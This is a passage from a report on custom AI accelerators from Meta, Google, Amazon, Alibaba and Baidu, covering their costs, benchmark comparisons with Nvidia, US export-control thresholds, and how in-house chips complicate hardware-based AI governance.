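A ranking model works very differently from a chatbot. It looks up stored lists of numbers that represent a user and thousands of possible posts, then does fairly little arithmetic to score each post. The lookup tables are enormous, so the chip needs a lot of memory, but not the fastest kind. The first two MTIA generations used the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops, and they drew little power.

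That design is a poor fit for large language models, whose speed is limited by memory access for every token. Meta's 2026 roadmap therefore relies on HBM. It also shortens the time between chips to about six months, which is sensible because a chip Meta designed for the ranking models of 2020 reached production just as demand moved to generative models. Broadcom is Meta's design partner, so the schedule also depends on Broadcom's engineers and access to factories. Meta still buys GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

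### T-Head and Kunlunxin

Alibaba and Baidu put their chip programs into separate companies. Alibaba founded T-Head in September 2018 by combining C-SKY, a Chinese chip designer it had bought that year, with a chip team from its own research academy. T-Head's first AI chip, the Hanguang 800, came out in 2019 and did only inference. Like Google's first TPU, it had a specific job, in this case sorting product images for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Alibaba said that merchants added a billion images a day and that the chip cut the time to sort them from an hour to five minutes. T-Head's newer accelerators, sold as Zhenwu, are for large AI models, and US export rules have given Alibaba a much stronger reason to use them.

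Baidu announced its first Kunlun chip in 2018, after several years of running AI models on reprogrammable chips. In 2021 it turned its chip unit into a company, Kunlunxin, and sold a minority stake to outside investors at a valuation of about $2 billion. Ouyang Jian, previously Baidu's chief chip architect, became Kunlunxin's chief executive. The company also sought customers other than Baidu, and in 2025 suppliers offering servers with its chips won orders from China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company.

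Kunlunxin and T-Head have since applied to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Baidu said in January 2026 that Kunlunxin had filed confidentially, and that it expected Kunlunxin to remain its subsidiary after the listing. T-Head's application became public in November 2026.

### What a listing changes

After a listing, a parent that keeps a majority of the votes still elects the chip company's board, but it is more limited in how it can use that control. Hong Kong's rules treat sales between a listed company and its parent as "connected transactions". The two sides need a written agreement with a yearly cap, independent directors have to review the terms, and for large amounts the other shareholders vote without the parent. Alibaba or Baidu could no longer simply tell its chip unit to deliver its entire output at cost.

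This affects the break-even calculation, because the parent's cost per chip now includes a profit it has to share. Suppose a chip costs $12,000 to make and the parent pays $16,000 for it. If outside shareholders own 40% of the chip company, they are entitled to $1,600 of the $4,000 profit, so the chip effectively costs the parent's own shareholders $13,600. In return, the outside shareholders have paid part of the fixed cost of designing it.

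The harder conflict is over who gets chips when they are scarce. A unit inside Baidu would normally serve Baidu first, but the managers of a listed company have to consider whether an outside customer would pay more and whether relying on one buyer makes the business look weak to investors. Amazon faces a mild form of this problem now that Annapurna has its own profit and loss account, but Andy Jassy can settle any dispute there himself.

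## What in-house chips change for compute supply and governance

Google's and Amazon's chips supplied roughly a quarter of the world's new AI computing power at the end of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments for the last quarter of that year in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, so Google and Amazon together accounted for about 27%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the total computing power of AI chips, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. These counts leave out the other four companies' chips. Epoch AI believes that Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon, so including those two would probably change little.

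Google doesn't publish its TPU volumes, so Epoch AI estimates them from the accounts of Broadcom, Google's design partner. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom accelerators, including probably about $12 billion from Google. Epoch AI divides Google's share by an estimated price per chip, based on the cost of the processor, memory and packaging plus a Broadcom margin of about 60%. It estimates that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, costs around $5,000 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. One research firm put the price at $8,000, in which case the same money would buy 50% more chips.

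The Amazon figures are even less reliable. Epoch AI first estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, mainly from the size of the data centers Amazon had built for Anthropic. It cut the estimate to 1.4 million in March 2026, according to its changelog, after Amazon disclosed its own number. If Google's shipments alone were off by a factor of 1.5, a typical margin for Epoch AI's estimates, the two companies' share for the quarter could be anywhere from 21% to 34%.

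### Shared packaging and memory

In-house chips add to the world's compute supply only if they get more computing out of whatever is scarce or bring in factory capacity that Nvidia would not have used. The evidence mostly suggests that they don't bring in such capacity. Broadcom places Google's orders with TSMC, which also packages Amazon's Trainium with CoWoS, the process Nvidia depends on. Packaging is tight through 2027, so a slot for Google usually leaves one fewer for Nvidia or Amazon.

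Epoch AI's figures allow a rough test of the first point. Nvidia's B200 has about twice as much memory as a Trainium2, and both chips arrived in late 2024. In its most common server, the B200 is worth about 2.5 H100 equivalents, while two Trainium2 chips together are worth 1.3. If HBM is the limit, putting it into Trainium2 instead of the B200 therefore yields only about half as much peak computing. Ironwood has about as much memory as a B200 and is worth 2.3 H100 equivalents, nearly the same. Peak computing may be the wrong measure for Trainium, which Amazon designed for memory speed. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to think that custom chips get more computing out of scarce memory.

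Over several years, large orders from more companies can persuade TSMC and the memory makers to build more capacity. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures don't separate the effect of custom chip orders from the effect of Nvidia's, and the 2023 surge came from Nvidia's H100.

The benefit to a single company is much clearer. At the end of 2025, Google owned more AI computing power than any other company because of its TPUs.

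### Ironwood against Nvidia's Blackwell

A custom chip can replace Nvidia's only if it does the same work at a competitive cost. In September, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, by Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported the first outside inference results for Ironwood. It compared Ironwood with the B200 and B300, two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU.

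All three chips ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, using 8-bit numbers. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Ibarra and colleagues varied how many requests a chip handled at once, which changed how long each user waited. They then divided the output by the estimated hourly cost of owning and running the chip.

| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
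| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token, at the same setting | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

Ironwood's best result came at 20 tokens per second per user, where it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Ironwood was only about 5% faster, so most of the advantage comes from its lower hourly cost. The published ratios imply hourly costs of about $1.21 for Ironwood, $1.73 for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300. The B200 would match Ironwood's tokens per dollar at this setting if its hourly cost fell by a third. Google has some room to respond. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* separates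 an outside customer's cost from Google's own, which is only $1.03 an hour.

The test favors Ironwood. It covers only one model, which Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning for the TPU, and it excludes 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood doesn't support directly. Nvidia's chips still lead when they use 4-bit numbers, though with some loss of quality. Even without 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B200 was cheaper at response times of around 30 seconds.

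The comparison also leaves out Nvidia's best system, the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. When operators use one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers, as Microsoft can with Maia 300, that rack does about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood at moderate response times. Google already splits the work this way for its own models, but its software for outside customers couldn't yet do it well. Ibarra and colleagues expect Ironwood to catch up within months, but until it does, a customer that can use the full Nvidia rack has good reason to buy it.

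### What TorchTPU does about lock-in

Meta designed PyTorch, the usual framework for AI programs, around Nvidia's GPUs. Google's earlier software for running PyTorch models on TPUs translated each operation into JAX, Google's own framework, which caused many problems. Google's newer software, TorchTPU, removes that step. A programmer uses PyTorch to put the data on a TPU, PyTorch passes each operation to Google's software, and a compiler turns the whole sequence into TPU instructions.

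Google released TorchTPU as open source in October 2026. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that existing programs need only a few configuration changes to use it. Amazon released its equivalent, TorchNeuron, the same week. Amazon also contributed code to PyTorch that separates several of the framework's features from Nvidia's hardware, which could help any chip maker.

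Both releases make it easier to get a program running, but fast inference still depends on kernels written for a particular chip. Many models also have dimensions that suit GPUs. Ironwood, like the first TPU, has a 256-by-256 grid of multiplying units. When a model's calculation is 128 numbers wide, the compiler fills the rest of the grid with zeros, so at least half of the units do no useful work. This happens in Meta's Llama 3 8B during the attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a width of 64, which caps that step at a quarter of the grid's capacity. GPUs split the work into smaller blocks and waste little capacity.

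A company that designs its own model can choose dimensions that fill the TPU's grid. The model then runs especially well on TPUs, which gives the company a new reason to stay with Google.

### Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors

Anthropic is the clearest case of a leading AI laboratory that relies heavily on custom chips. It says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and that this lets it match each task to the best chip and makes its service more resilient. Amazon is its main cloud provider and training partner. Amazon and Google also have billions of dollars at stake as investors in Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026).

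Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, measured by electricity, with a range of 35% to 70%. Anthropic's total capacity is also uncertain, because the figure of about 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to its investors. If half of that was Trainium2, Anthropic was using around 58% of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had installed.

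Google's share is set to grow. Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood chips, buying at least 400,000 and renting the rest from Google. A million Ironwoods provide as much compute as 2.3 million H100s, about twice what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Google and Broadcom also help finance these systems by agreeing to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, which makes the debt cheaper.

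Anthropic has reduced its dependence on Nvidia by depending more on Amazon and Google. Both own part of Anthropic, and Google also competes with it directly through Gemini. The two companies need Anthropic too, because a chip program pays off only at high volume, and Amazon would struggle to find another customer for more than half of its Trainium2 chips. This mutual dependence makes a sudden cutoff unlikely, but it would also make leaving costly for Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic has spread the risk somewhat by adding capacity from SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave.

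### How export controls treat custom chips

US export controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. If it does 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, its TPP is still 8,000, so a company gains nothing by quoting a different number format.

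In October 2023, the Commerce Department set the main threshold at 4,800. Companies need a license to send chips at or above it to China and a number of other countries. The table applies the formula to chips in this report, using their 8-bit speeds.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 92 | 736 |
| Worked example | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | 1,299 | 10,392 |
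| Nvidia's H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| Google's Ironwood | about 4,550 | about 36,400 |

A second test stops designers from avoiding the threshold with smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a license if its TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters is 5.92 or more. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 square millimeters scores 8, so it needs a license even though its TPP is below 4,800.

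In January 2026, the department replaced its presumption of refusal for China with case-by-case review of license applications for chips above the threshold that have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with better memory, qualifies. Trainium2 is slow enough, but the rule also requires that a chip be commercially available in the United States, which could exclude one that Amazon only rents out.

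The threshold applies whether or not anyone sells the chip. Google needs an export license even to ship TPUs to its own data center in a restricted country. But a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data center, for example, receives no hardware, and the export rules have generally not treated remote use as an export. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that cloud companies may need a license if they know a customer is training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use more broadly. Outside customers mostly rent Google's and Amazon's chips through the cloud, so the gap in the rules on remote use matters more for those chips than for Nvidia's.

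Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin design their own chips, so their main obstacle is manufacturing. Under a US rule from January 2025, foundries must assume that any processor made with 16-nanometer or more advanced technology is a restricted AI chip, unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it or a trusted packager confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. The rule applies to TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea because both use American equipment. T-Head and Kunlunxin therefore have to rely mainly on Chinese foundries, which have less advanced equipment, for their most powerful designs. US rules also restrict the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China.

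### Chips that leave no sales record

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) argues that governments can oversee AI through its hardware. It gives four reasons: large clusters of chips are easy to detect, governments can deny people access to chips, the number and speed of chips are easy to measure, and a few companies control the supply chain. Custom chips weaken the last of these advantages at the design stage. When Nvidia designed nearly all accelerators, a government could ask one company who had bought what, or require it to change its product. Now a government has to deal with several companies, and some of their chips go straight from the foundry into the designer's own data centers.

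Epoch AI's errors give some idea of how much harder in-house chips are to count than Nvidia's. Its model put Nvidia's Blackwell shipments through October 2025 at 2.54 million, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed. Its first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was almost 80% too high, although most of those chips were probably in a few enormous sites visible in satellite images. Google's chips are easier to trace because Broadcom bills Google for them and reports the revenue to its shareholders.

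Chip production in China is even harder to observe. For 2025, the Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. The department may have been counting only chips made entirely in China, but estimates that differ fourfold are a poor basis for policy. The planned listings of T-Head and Kunlunxin could help a little, since a listed company must publish some details of its sales to its parent.

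Governments, unlike outside researchers, could require Google and Amazon to report how many chips they install. Without sales records, the public would have difficulty checking these reports, but this is a smaller problem than having no way to count the chips at all.

### A few owners and one main foundry

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, whoever designs them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most leading laboratories rent computing power from companies like these. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries. The providers would keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and cut off any that break the rules.

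Having cloud providers report on AI developers would work best where the two are separate companies. Google and Meta develop leading models on their own hardware, so they would be reporting on themselves. Amazon and Google would also be reporting on Anthropic, in which both have invested. These providers may still keep accurate records, but a regulator would need the power to inspect them.

TSMC is in some ways a better source of information because it has to know how many processors it makes for each customer, though it doesn't necessarily know where they end up. In 2024, it stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a processor it had made for Sophgo reportedly matched one inside a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. A foundry can learn little about a chip's final user from a custom design, which is why the 2025 rule requires foundries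 to presume that advanced chips are subject to export controls. Cloud records are better evidence of who uses the chips.

### Checks built into chips

Some researchers and officials want chips to provide evidence of their location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a check based on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal could make a longer round trip in that time. Using several servers can narrow down the area. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on export-controlled chips.

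In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches and backdoors into chips because hackers could exploit them. His objection applies only weakly to a location check, which reveals much less than a backdoor and can't disable a chip. But a location check would be of little use for a TPU in one of Google's own buildings, because its location is seldom in doubt.

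For such chips, it is more useful to know what they are computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later check a developer's account of its training runs. Richard Ho, who led OpenAI's hardware program, has also argued for safety features in hardware, including a way to shut systems down. He pointed out in September 2025 that software safety measures are designed on the assumption that the hardware beneath them is secure.

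With custom chips, every designer would have to build such features separately, and the company under inspection would control both the hardware and its secret keys. Outside auditors would have to check the design before tape-out. A feature that governments required today would first appear in chips two or more years from now, and data centers would keep running older chips for several years after that.
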